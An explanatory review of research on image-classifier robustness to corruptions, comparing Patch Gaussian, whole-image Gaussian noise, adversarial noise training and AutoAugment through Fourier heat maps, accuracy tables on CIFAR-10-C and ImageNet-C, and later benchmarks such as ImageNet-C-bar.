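Training ResNet-50 with noise over the whole image made it worse on ImageNet-C's fog and contrast changes, while training it with Patch Gaussian made it slightly better on both. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) attribute the harm to the scale of the patterns a network uses. Four of the paper's five authors also wrote the Patch Gaussian paper, which applies the same analysis to its own networks. Both papers are mainly about corruption robustness.

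### Spatial frequency

The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, each a set of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of cycles it completes across the image. A sky that slowly fades from dark to light consists mostly of low frequencies, while the weave of a jacket has high ones. In a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the slowest wave completes one cycle and the fastest completes 16, alternating between light and dark at every pixel.

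Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, so most of its power is in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it has the same average power at every frequency. As the noise increases, it therefore obscures fine detail long before large shapes. Blur mainly removes high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly alter low ones.

Fine detail can contain a lot of information about the label. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images filtered to keep only some frequencies. Accuracy was above 30% with only the lowest frequencies, when the images looked like blobs of colour. It was above 50% with only high frequencies, although people could barely see anything in these images until the researchers rescaled the pixel values.

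Ordinary networks classify images poorly from high frequencies alone. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 versions of ResNet-50, trained in different ways, on images with only high frequencies. Even the best version averaged only about 9% accuracy. So although the fine detail is informative, a network trained on complete images uses it together with the rest of the picture.

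### The Fourier heat map

A Fourier heat map measures how easily each frequency disturbs a classifier. Let U_{i,j} be a wave with frequency i in one direction and j in the other, scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 1. Yin and colleagues add it to a test image X:

X′ = X + r·v·U_{i,j},

where v is the strength and r is +1 or −1 at random. They do this separately in each colour channel and record the share of altered images that the classifier f gets wrong:

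E(i, j) = P[ f(X′) ≠ y ].

Repeating this for every i and j gives a map of error rates, with the lowest frequencies in the centre and the highest at the edges. All the waves have the same norm, so differences across the map come from the classifier's sensitivity and not from stronger changes to the image.

On CIFAR-10, v is 4, which changes a pixel value by at most 0.18, or about 45 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, v is 15.7, but the larger image spreads the wave over more pixels, so the largest change is only about 0.10.

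The ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation (σ up to 0.1) and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. Gaussian augmentation had the same effects on ImageNet, with σ up to 0.4.

Yin and colleagues checked this with random noise restricted to a band of frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two. With high-frequency noise, it did far worse than the others.

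### Two costs of ignoring fine detail

A simplified calculation shows why training with noise discourages a network from using fine detail. Suppose the strength of a coarse pattern varies between images with a standard deviation of s = 10, and that of a fine pattern with s = 0.5. Noise adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1 to both. The best linear estimate of a pattern's original strength multiplies its noisy strength by

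s² / (s² + 1).

This factor is 0.99 for the coarse pattern and 0.20 for the fine one. A network that learns these factors and applies them to a clean image removes most of the fine pattern. If the fine pattern helps to identify the class, clean accuracy falls. Fine detail plausibly does help with photographs, because in Zhang and colleagues' filtering tests, many images that only the ordinary ImageNet network had labelled correctly needed their fine detail to be classified correctly.

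The network must then rely more on coarse patterns, which fog and contrast changes alter. Frequency can therefore explain both the loss of clean accuracy and the trade-off between different corruptions. The calculation also shows that neither effect is strictly necessary, because a network that first estimated the noise level could use a factor close to 1 for both patterns whenever the image was clean.

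### Filters as a test of cause

Noise training changes many things in a network, so a heat map and an accuracy score can change together without one causing the other. Yin and colleagues tested the cause more directly by putting a fixed filter in front of the network during both training and testing. On CIFAR-10, their low-pass filter kept waves of up to 7 cycles in each direction. Their high-pass filter was much milder, removing just the average brightness of each colour channel and the waves that vary only horizontally or only vertically.

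| CIFAR-10 test images | Ordinary | Gaussian | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 53.7% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 64.5% | 88.4% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 91.6% | 62.3% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 88.1% | 94.6% |
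| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 78.1% | 95.3% |
| All fifteen corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 83.0% | 67.5% | 86.1% |
| mCE | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.892 | 1.445 | 0.638 |

Gaussian augmentation raised accuracy on shot noise by almost 25 points and lowered accuracy on contrast by 25. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose by more than 5 points, but mean corruption error (mCE) hardly improved. The augmented network's error was about a quarter of the ordinary network's on shot noise, but 2.8 times as high on fog and 2.4 times as high on contrast. The size of the contrast loss depends on the reference network, and Ford and colleagues' ordinary network scored ten points higher on contrast than this one.

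The low-pass filter lowered accuracy on clean images, fog and contrast, so losing fine detail can reduce accuracy on all three. But the filter raised accuracy on shot noise by only 7 points, so most of Gaussian augmentation's benefit on noise must come from something other than losing fine detail. For example, noise training may also teach a network to cope with low-frequency noise, which a low-pass filter lets through.

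The filter reproduced only about half of the loss on contrast. The rest may have little to do with frequency. Reducing contrast makes every pattern in the image fainter, and a network trained with noise may have learned to ignore faint patterns.

The clearest support for the explanation came from the high-pass filter on ImageNet. It raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%. It lowered accuracy on shot noise from 42.9% to 38.4% and clean accuracy by 1.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, but by much less on fog than on noise.

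### What Patch Gaussian keeps

Lopes and colleagues made two heat maps, one showing test error and the other showing how much each wave changes the first layer's output. In networks trained with noise over the whole image, the first layer hardly responded to high frequencies, so later layers could not use them. In networks trained with Cutout, the first layer responded strongly to high frequencies, but high-frequency waves could still easily disturb the predictions.

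In networks trained with Patch Gaussian, the first layer let high frequencies through, but the predictions were fairly insensitive to high-frequency waves. Some of the first layer's filters picked out fine patterns, and these filters were missing after training with whole-image noise. On high-pass-filtered images, Patch Gaussian networks were about as accurate as ordinary and Cutout networks, while the network trained with whole-image noise did much worse. This accuracy result is better evidence than the heat maps that Patch Gaussian networks use fine detail, because a first layer could pass on detail that the rest of the network never used.

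Patch Gaussian may work this way because it leaves part of most training images clean, so fine detail remains useful there. Later layers can then learn to discount fine detail only where it looks like noise.

For this analysis, Lopes and colleagues used whole-image noise with σ up to 1.0, ten times the maximum in their accuracy comparison. The higher maximum makes the effect easier to see. It also matches the maximum for Patch Gaussian, so a lower maximum noise level can't explain the difference in how the networks treat fine detail. The network in the main heat maps is not the one from the accuracy comparison, but Lopes and colleagues report that predictions became less sensitive to high frequencies at all noise strengths.

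They did not test whether the retained detail is what preserves clean accuracy. One test would be to put the same low-pass filter in front of a Patch Gaussian network and a Gaussian one, and see whether the gap in clean accuracy disappears.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FastDINOv2*, later found similar gains in vision transformers, a very different kind of network. They trained the transformers without labels on images from 100 ImageNet classes, with and without patches of noise, then fitted a simple classifier to the learned features.

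| Test images | Without noise patches | With noise patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 73.5% | 74.1% |
| Shot noise | 21.3% | 45.7% |
| Fog | 38.4% | 40.2% |
| Contrast | 45.8% | 47.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 37.2% | 35.4% |

The patches more than doubled accuracy on shot noise without lowering it on clean images, fog or contrast. Accuracy on blur fell slightly, which is hard to reconcile with the frequency explanation, because a network that depends less on fine detail should lose less accuracy when blur removes it. The experiment didn't compare the patches with noise over the whole image, so it can't show that limiting noise to a patch protected clean accuracy.

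The same paper combines noise patches with an early training stage on low-resolution images. For the 100 classes, this gave 78.4% clean accuracy and 52.9% on corrupted images, compared with 78.6% and 46.8% for ordinary training. With a larger network on the full ImageNet, however, clean accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.2%, and the error on corrupted images was almost the same (56.7% against 56.5%). The larger experiment is mainly evidence of computational efficiency, because the combined method used less than half the computation.

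### Training on noise that resembles fog

If robustness depended only on frequency, training with low-frequency noise should help with fog. To test this, Yin and colleagues built a "fog noise" by giving each wave an independent random strength, with a typical size that matched the fog corruption at that frequency. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with this noise and tested it on actual fog.

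| Fog severity | Ordinary training | Training with fog noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, and by 28 points at the highest, even though the network's heat map had improved at low frequencies. A better heat map at a corruption's frequencies therefore does not guarantee better accuracy on that corruption.

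Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are harder to ignore than high ones because they contain most of a photograph's content. It may also matter that a heat map tests one wave at a time, while fog combines many waves in a particular way. Fog noise has the same average strength as real fog at each frequency, but real fog lightens the picture and reduces its contrast, while fog noise is as likely to darken an area as to lighten it.

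### AutoAugment and variety

Noise training helps with some corruptions and harms others, so Yin and colleagues suggest training on more varied changes. They tested AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mix of image changes that Lopes and colleagues later combined with Patch Gaussian. Before testing it, Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes, which also appear in the benchmark.

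AutoAugment's mCE on CIFAR-10-C was 0.64, compared with 0.98 for Gaussian augmentation and 1.08 for adversarial training. It beat ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation and raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points. On twelve ImageNet-C corruptions applied in memory, AutoAugment raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 58.8%, compared with 57.4% for Gaussian augmentation. It also raised clean accuracy from 76.2% to 77.3%, while Gaussian augmentation lowered it to 74.3%.

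Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C scores are not comparable with Patch Gaussian's, because their set of corruptions has speckle noise and Gaussian blur instead of Gaussian noise and frost.

AutoAugment differs from Gaussian augmentation in more than variety. Its designers chose it for clean accuracy, which makes a loss there unlikely, and some of its remaining changes may resemble the test corruptions. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues tested variety more directly by training CIFAR-10 networks on all but one of the corruptions they could apply to training images, then testing them on the one left out. Accuracy was 90.6% on fog and 90.2% on contrast, compared with 71.9% and 57.0% with Gaussian augmentation. Average clean accuracy was 95.5%, 0.8 points below ordinary training. So variety removed most of the trade-off between corruptions, but not all of the loss on clean images.

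AutoAugment did not improve robustness at every frequency either. Its ImageNet heat map had the largest area of low error around the centre, but the network trained with it made more errors than the ordinary network at some frequencies.

### Does using low frequencies make a classifier robust?

Some researchers have concluded more broadly from this work that classifiers should use more low-frequency information. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this on their 48 networks and found no meaningful correlation between a network's low-frequency bias and its corruption robustness. They measured the bias as accuracy on low-pass-filtered images divided by clean accuracy. Networks with some ability to use high frequencies tended to have higher clean accuracy and corruption robustness, though the benefit levelled off or reversed beyond a certain point.

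The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because Yin and colleagues predict gains on some corruptions and losses on others, and these can cancel out in an average. A network's low-frequency bias is therefore a poor guide to its overall score.

Attempts to bias networks toward low frequencies have had mixed results. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), training that favoured low frequencies raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 0.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) reports that a penalty on large weights suppressed a network's high-frequency filters. The network did better on low-resolution images but became more fragile under Gaussian noise, whereas the simple account predicts that it would become less fragile.

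The benefit of low frequencies also depends on the kind of image. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks such as recognising tissue types and fabrics, where the label depends mostly on texture. Ordinary networks relied heavily on a few low-frequency patterns, which the researchers attribute to shading and camera effects. Removing those frequencies from training and test images raised clean accuracy by up to 10% and accuracy in mild fog by up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by only 0.6%, not much more than the variation between runs. Yin and colleagues' account, developed on photographs of objects, may therefore not apply to textures.

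Heat maps are still used to measure robustness. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) reports that its training method for networks with few weights lowered errors on CIFAR-10 heat maps and improved accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images. It leaves a systematic check of the connection to future work.

Frequency explains even less about adversarial robustness. Attacks on ordinary networks contain a lot of high-frequency change compared with photographs, which led several researchers to propose JPEG compression as a defence. These defences failed, and Yin and colleagues' heat maps suggest this was because an ordinary network is fragile at almost every frequency, so an adversary can use the ones that compression keeps. Attacks on their adversarially trained network were concentrated in the low frequencies.

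Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested separately whether a network's reliance on certain frequencies correlates with adversarial robustness and whether it causes it. They started with networks trained to match recordings of human brain activity, some of which resist attacks better than ordinary networks. They inferred which frequencies each network relied on from the frequencies in successful attacks on it. Adversarial robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with reliance on waves of 28 to 56 cycles per image, and of 0.87 with reliance on waves below 3.5 cycles.

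They then trained new networks to rely on each of these bands by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. Relying on the lowest frequencies gave at most a modest gain, even though it changed the networks' use of frequencies far more than the brain recordings had. Relying on the band with the 0.98 correlation made the networks easier to attack.

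## Re-tests with noise over the whole image

Lopes and colleagues found that noise over the whole image lowered clean accuracy in most of their experiments, but they used only one training recipe. They trained each network from scratch and added noise to every image, with σ drawn at random up to a maximum. Rusak and colleagues changed all three choices and found almost no loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet. Their gains on corrupted images were also larger than those published for Patch Gaussian. These experiments all concern corruption robustness.

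### Fine-tuning with noise on half of the images

Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary ImageNet images and trained it for another 30 to 90 epochs at a low learning rate. They added Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch and left the rest clean to preserve clean accuracy. Of the several noise levels they tried, about σ = 0.5 worked best, which is strong enough to push a third of mid-grey values outside the range 0 to 1.

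The table shows accuracy on clean images and on the released ImageNet-C files. The Patch Gaussian figures come from Lopes and colleagues' paper.

| Training | Clean | All fifteen corruptions | Without noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Speckle noise | 75.8% | 46.4% | 44.5% |
| Gaussian noise, several σ | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
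| Adversarial noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 43.6% | 43.7% |

With σ = 0.5, accuracy on corrupted images rose by 10.2 points and clean accuracy fell by only 0.2. Most of the gain came from the noise corruptions, but accuracy on the other corruptions still rose by 4.8 points. Training with speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels, also helped. Speckle noise is one of the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning, so this training used none of the fifteen test corruptions.

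The actual drop in clean accuracy may be somewhat larger than 0.2 points. Rusak and colleagues compared the noise-trained network with the one they had downloaded, not with a copy fine-tuned on clean images for just as long. They found that lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning helped a lot, so such a copy might have scored above 76.1%.

Rusak and colleagues also repeated the experiment with InceptionV3, the network in which Ford and colleagues had found a clear loss of clean accuracy.

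| InceptionV3 | Clean: ordinary | Clean: noise | Corrupted: ordinary | Corrupted: noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ford and colleagues, σ up to 0.4 on every image | 75.9% | 74.2% | 38.8% | 42.7% |
| Rusak and colleagues, σ = 0.4 on half of the images | 77.2% | 78.1% | 41.6% | 49.5% |

Both recipes used the same network design and maximum noise level, but one lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points and the other raised it by 0.9. The rise may come from the extra training rather than the noise. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that strong noise over the whole image does not have to lower clean accuracy on ImageNet.

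Training with noise seems to work better when it starts from an already trained model. Rusak and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with noise from scratch, for 120 epochs, and got worse results than with fine-tuning.

### Learning the most harmful noise

Gaussian noise is only one way to disturb pixels at random. Rusak and colleagues therefore trained a second, much smaller network, the generator, to find the kind of noise that harms the classifier most. The generator takes Gaussian noise as input and transforms the values at each pixel separately. The result is rescaled to a fixed length ε, here 135, which is about the length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping. If θ stands for the classifier's parameters and φ for the generator's, adversarial noise training solves

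min over θ of max over φ of E[ L(clip(x + δ), y; θ) ], with δ drawn from the generator and ‖δ‖₂ = ε.

Ordinary adversarial training searches for the worst change to each image. The generator doesn't take the image as input, so it can only learn a distribution of noise that is harmful on average. The generator and the classifier take turns to update. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% of the images get noise from the current generator, and 20% get noise from earlier ones so that the classifier stays robust to them. A new generator starts from scratch every third of an epoch.

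Rusak and colleagues measured how harmful the learned noise was by increasing its strength on each test image until the classifier made an error. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the median noise length needed to cause an error was 39.0 with Gaussian noise and 15.7 with learned noise. Training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 raised these medians to 74.8 and 31.8, and adversarial noise training raised them to 136.7 and 95.4.

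The benefit on other corruptions was much smaller. With the noise corruptions excluded, adversarial noise training scored 47.7%, 0.6 points more than training with plain Gaussian noise. A version whose noise could be correlated across 3×3 pixels scored 47.0%, although it did better on snow. Combining that version with repainted images gave 50.6%, but clean accuracy fell to 74.1%.

The clean accuracy of 76.0% is also the highest of five results. Rusak and colleagues tried generators with one to five layers, which produced classifiers with clean accuracies of 75.1%, 75.5%, 75.3%, 76.0% and 74.0%, and they used the four-layer generator. The average loss over the five was about 0.9 points, so adversarial noise training does not reliably preserve clean accuracy.

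### Is noise over the whole image better than a patch?

Rusak and colleagues copied Patch Gaussian's scores from its paper because Lopes and colleagues had released no trained networks. The ordinary networks in the two papers differ, so the comparison is less direct than it appears in the first table. It is fairer to compare each network with the ordinary one from the same paper. Lopes and colleagues published errors relative to AlexNet, which can be converted back into accuracies. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

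| ResNet-50 training | Clean | All fifteen corruptions | Without noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lopes and colleagues: whole image, σ up to 0.1 | −0.8 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Lopes and colleagues: Patch Gaussian | −0.4 | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| Rusak and colleagues: speckle noise | −0.3 | +7.2 | +2.2 |
| Rusak and colleagues: whole image, σ = 0.5 | −0.2 | +10.2 | +4.8 |

Noise with σ = 0.5 over the whole image still outperforms Patch Gaussian on both clean and corrupted images. Speckle noise and Patch Gaussian perform about equally when the noise corruptions are excluded.

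The table also shows that the whole-image noise in the Patch Gaussian paper was weak. Before clipping, the average squared noise per pixel was 0.003 in the training images of the network trained with it, compared with 0.087 for Patch Gaussian and 0.125 for Rusak and colleagues' network.

Patch Gaussian seems to have an advantage on fog and contrast. It was 54% accurate on fog, compared with 44% for noise over the whole image. About six of those ten points come from a difference between the ordinary networks, since the one in the Patch Gaussian paper was about 52% accurate on fog and the one used by Rusak and colleagues was 46% accurate. Compared with those networks, Patch Gaussian gained about 2 points on fog and noise over the whole image lost about 2. On contrast, Patch Gaussian gained about 3 points and noise over the whole image gained nothing. These results fit the frequency explanation.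 Noise over the whole image gained more on most other corruptions, including frosted-glass blur, where it gained 11 points and Patch Gaussian gained 1.

Rusak and colleagues' network had several other advantages. It started from a trained network, half of its training images were completely clean, and they chose σ using ImageNet-C scores, whereas Lopes and colleagues chose their settings on Gaussian noise alone. Patch Gaussian can also do better than its published scores. In Mintun and colleagues' retraining, it lowered ResNet-50's error on the fifteen corruptions by 8.8 points, though on uncompressed images.

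So the published results show that a patch isn't needed to avoid most of the trade-off on ImageNet, but they don't show that noise over the whole image is better than a patch.

### σ-overfitting

A network can adapt too closely to one strength of noise. Kireev and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.05 on every image, then measured its loss under different amounts of noise. The loss was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and rose with either less or more noise. They call this σ-overfitting.

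The geometry of noise helps to explain this result. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.05, the noise vector has a typical length of 2.77, with a standard deviation of only about 0.04. The noisy copies of an image therefore lie in a thin shell around it, and training on them alone does not guarantee that the classifier is accurate inside the shell, where the clean image is.

Leaving half of each batch clean adds training examples at the centre of the shell. Kireev and colleagues compared this with adding noise to every image, using ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch and the σ that gave the best accuracy on corrupted images. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

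| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: corrupted | ImageNet-100: clean | ImageNet-100: corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Noise on half of the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |

On CIFAR-10, leaving half of the images clean improved both clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images. On ImageNet-100, adding noise to every image did not help. The best σ was 0.001, the smallest value tried and about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Adding noise to half of the images raised accuracy on corrupted images by 7.7 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points.

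Including clean images in each batch is therefore not enough to remove the trade-off. Fine-tuning may explain why Rusak and colleagues lost so little clean accuracy. Kireev and colleagues also tested adversarial noise training on ImageNet-100, and only for this method did they fine-tune an ordinary network. The method reached 85.9% on clean images and 57.7% on corrupted ones, better on both than training with Gaussian noise on half of the images. However, the two methods also used different kinds of noise. Full ImageNet has about ten times as many training images as ImageNet-100, which could also reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

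σ-overfitting seems to conflict with Rusak and colleagues' finding that a single σ works best. The conflict mostly disappears when noise is separated from the other corruptions. On the three noise corruptions, their network trained with several values of σ was about 65% accurate, compared with 58% for the one trained only with σ = 0.5. A network that has adapted to a single strong noise level should do worse at the benchmark's weaker levels, as this one did. On blur, weather and digital corruptions, the single σ was better by 1.9 points. These corruptions don't contain noise of a particular strength, so strong training noise may help with them even if the network handles moderate noise less well.

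Both papers show signs of the same weakness. Rusak and colleagues' σ = 0.5 network typically made its first error at a noise length of 74.8, or a σ of about 0.19. Kireev and colleagues trained an ImageNet-100 network with noise in half of each batch, and its loss peaked at about σ = 0.2, where it was 1.6 times as high as at σ = 0.45. Both networks had trained only on clean images and strongly noisy ones.

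σ-overfitting does not explain the loss of clean accuracy in the Patch Gaussian paper, because Lopes and colleagues drew σ at random, starting from zero. Kireev and colleagues describe this scheme as lying between noise on every image and noise on half of them.

### Patches with uniform noise

Hendrycks and colleagues tested Patch Uniform, a version of Patch Gaussian with uniform noise, to reduce the overlap with the benchmark's noise. They trained ResNet-50 from scratch and tuned the method over 30 settings.

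| ResNet-50 training | Clean accuracy | mCE | mCE without noise | ImageNet-P flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 80.6 | 80.8 | 57.2 |
| Patch Uniform | 75.5% | 74.3 | 75.8 | 45.3 |

The scores that exclude noise are averages of the published errors on the other twelve corruptions. Patch Uniform reduced the error on eleven of these and left it unchanged on fog. Patches of noise therefore help with corruptions quite unlike the noise used in training.

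ImageNet-P tests whether a network's prediction stays the same as an image slowly changes, for example as it gets brighter or rotates. The flip rate is how often the prediction changes between neighbouring frames, as a percentage of AlexNet's rate. Patch Uniform reduced it from 57 to 32 on Gaussian noise, and from 57.5 to 49.5 on average over the changes other than noise.

ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points, similar to its loss of 0.4 with Patch Gaussian. So limiting the noise to a patch did not fully preserve clean accuracy in either paper. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test uniform noise over the whole image, so we don't know whether the patch reduced the loss.

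Their ordinary ResNet-50 had an mCE of 80.6, while the one in the Patch Gaussian paper had 75.3. That difference is larger than Patch Gaussian's whole improvement, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

### An experiment that would isolate the patch

To find out whether the patch itself matters, an experiment would have to keep the starting network, training time and distribution of σ the same, and change only where the noise goes. The patches selected for ResNet-50 cover 26% of an image on average, so the following four runs would be a good start:

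| Run | Pixels with noise |
| --- | --- |
| Clean control | None |
| Whole image | Every pixel in 26% of the images |
| Patch | A random square in each image, covering 26% on average |
| Scattered | A random 26% of the pixels in each image |

The three noisy runs would have the same average number of noisy pixels. If the patch run had higher clean accuracy than the whole-image run and was at least as robust, mixing clean and noisy areas in an image would be useful. A difference between the patch and scattered runs would show that it matters whether the noisy pixels are next to each other. Each run would need several values of σ, because the best noise level may differ between runs, and several random seeds, because the differences in clean accuracy so far are only a few tenths of a point. The four extra corruptions could be used to choose σ.

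The share of noisy images would be worth varying too. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) varied the share of blurred training images on CIFAR-10. The loss on clean images generally rose with that share, but the benefit on blurred test images levelled off once about 5% of the training images were blurred. If Gaussian noise behaves similarly on ImageNet, noise on half of the images may be far more than necessary.

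*An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) describes a partial test of the patch by Lopes and colleagues. They compared Patch Gaussian with Cutout followed by Gaussian noise, and with Cutout or Gaussian noise applied alone to half of the batches. Patch Gaussian had the lowest error on corrupted images and kept its high accuracy on clean ones. This is some evidence that the patch has a benefit beyond that of including clean images in training. The result is hard to reconcile with Rusak and colleagues' strong results unless fine-tuning or the choice of σ explains the difference, and their tests suggest that both matter.

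Comparing the clean and corrupted accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks in Duong and colleagues' grid would show how patch size affects accuracy at each noise level, but not how mixing in completely clean images affects it.

A random square may not be the best place for the noise. In *Balancing Robustness and Sensitivity using Feature Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Glasner and colleagues (2021) choose pixels by how strongly each one affects the loss. They train the network's features to stay the same when they add Gaussian noise to the least important pixels, and to change when they add it to the most important ones. They report better generalization on noisy images. They reason that a network trained to ignore small changes everywhere may also ignore rare details that determine the label.

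## Corruptions outside the benchmarks and later augmentations

Models tested on ImageNet-C must not be trained on its fifteen corruptions, but an augmentation can still closely resemble some of them, as Patch Gaussian resembles the three noise corruptions. This section is about corruption robustness unless stated otherwise.

### Measuring how closely training resembles the test

Mintun and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small experiment. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks on pictures made by overlaying randomly changed copies of each image, using one simple kind of change per network. They then tested all the networks on motion blur, which none had been trained on. Networks trained with geometric changes, such as shifts, did far better than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour changes did no better. The geometric changes probably helped because overlaid shifted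 copies look like a blurred picture.

To measure this kind of resemblance, they describe an image change t by its average effect on the features of an ordinary network:

f(t) = E[ g(t(x)) − g(x) ].

Here g(x) is the list of values in the network's last hidden layer, and the average is over a fixed sample of images. Two changes count as similar if they move the features in a similar way, even if their code has nothing in common.

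An augmentation is random, so it produces many different changes. The minimal sample distance (MSD) between an augmentation A and a corruption C is the distance from the corruption's average to the closest of these:

MSD(A, C) = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − E[ f(c) ] ‖.

On CIFAR-10, a ranges over 100,000 random draws from the augmentation, and the average of f(c) is over 100 draws of the corruption.

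A simplified example with two features shows why they use the closest draw rather than the average. Suppose blur sits at (4, 0) and noise at (0, 4). An augmentation that applies one or the other with equal probability has its average at (2, 2), which is 2.8 away from both, but its MSD to both is zero. The MSD is the better guide because a network can learn a corruption from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

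They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic image changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between MSD and error was above 0.6. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise but only 0.27 for brightness, so MSD doesn't predict error well for every corruption.

Mintun and colleagues also tested the cause more directly. They drew 100,000 image transformations from AugMix, a varied augmentation, and trained networks on small subsets of them. Training on about 100 of the transformations most similar to the test corruptions gave an error roughly 1 point lower than the full method. Using the least similar ones instead raised the error by around 5 points.

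### New corruptions unlike ImageNet-C

If much of an augmentation's benefit comes from its similarity to the test corruptions, it should help less on dissimilar ones. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions from common image filters and kinds of noise. They sampled many possible sets of ten on which an ordinary network did about as well as on ImageNet-C, then kept the ten corruptions that added most to the sets' distance from ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation performed. They called the resulting benchmark ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar") and made a CIFAR-10 counterpart.

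The table shows average error for ResNet-50. The last column gives the reduction in error compared with ordinary training, first on ImageNet-C and then on the new corruptions.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | Change | Reduction, old → new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | −0.4 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | +0.7 | 3.1 → 2.0 |
| Repainted images | 52.4% | 55.8% | +3.4 | 5.7 → 1.9 |
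| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | +3.2 | 8.9 → 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | +7.3 | 8.8 → 1.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | +5.1 | 9.3 → 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | +4.4 | 11.5 → 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | +7.3 | 17.1 → 9.4 |

Every augmentation did worse on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian and the combination in the last row both lost 7.3 points, but the combination kept more than half of its benefit, while Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth. On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good.

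Five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as their design or a very large training set, showed no such pattern. Their errors changed by −3.4 to +1.1 points, so the new corruptions are not harder in general.

Even the remaining 1.1 points of Patch Gaussian's improvement come mostly from one corruption, blue-noise sampling, which scatters dark pixels over the image much as impulse noise scatters bright ones. Error on that corruption fell from 68.6% to 60.3%, while the average error on the other nine fell by only 0.3 points.

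On CIFAR-10, the errors were as follows.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C̄ | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 27.0% | 27.1% | +0.1 |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | +1.6 |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | +4.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | +6.8 |

Patch Gaussian kept a third of its benefit here, but all of it again came from one corruption, blue-noise sampling. The average error over the other nine corruptions was 25.4% with ordinary training and 25.5% with Patch Gaussian, though the effect varied widely among them. Patch Gaussian lowered the error on randomly drawn lines from 26.2% to 20.6%, but raised it from 42.9% to 59.5% on chromatic aberration, a lens fault that misaligns the colours.

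By these distances, Patch Gaussian is close to the three noise corruptions, as expected, but also to frosted-glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels. Any earlier score that leaves out only the noise corruptions may therefore still slightly overstate its robustness.

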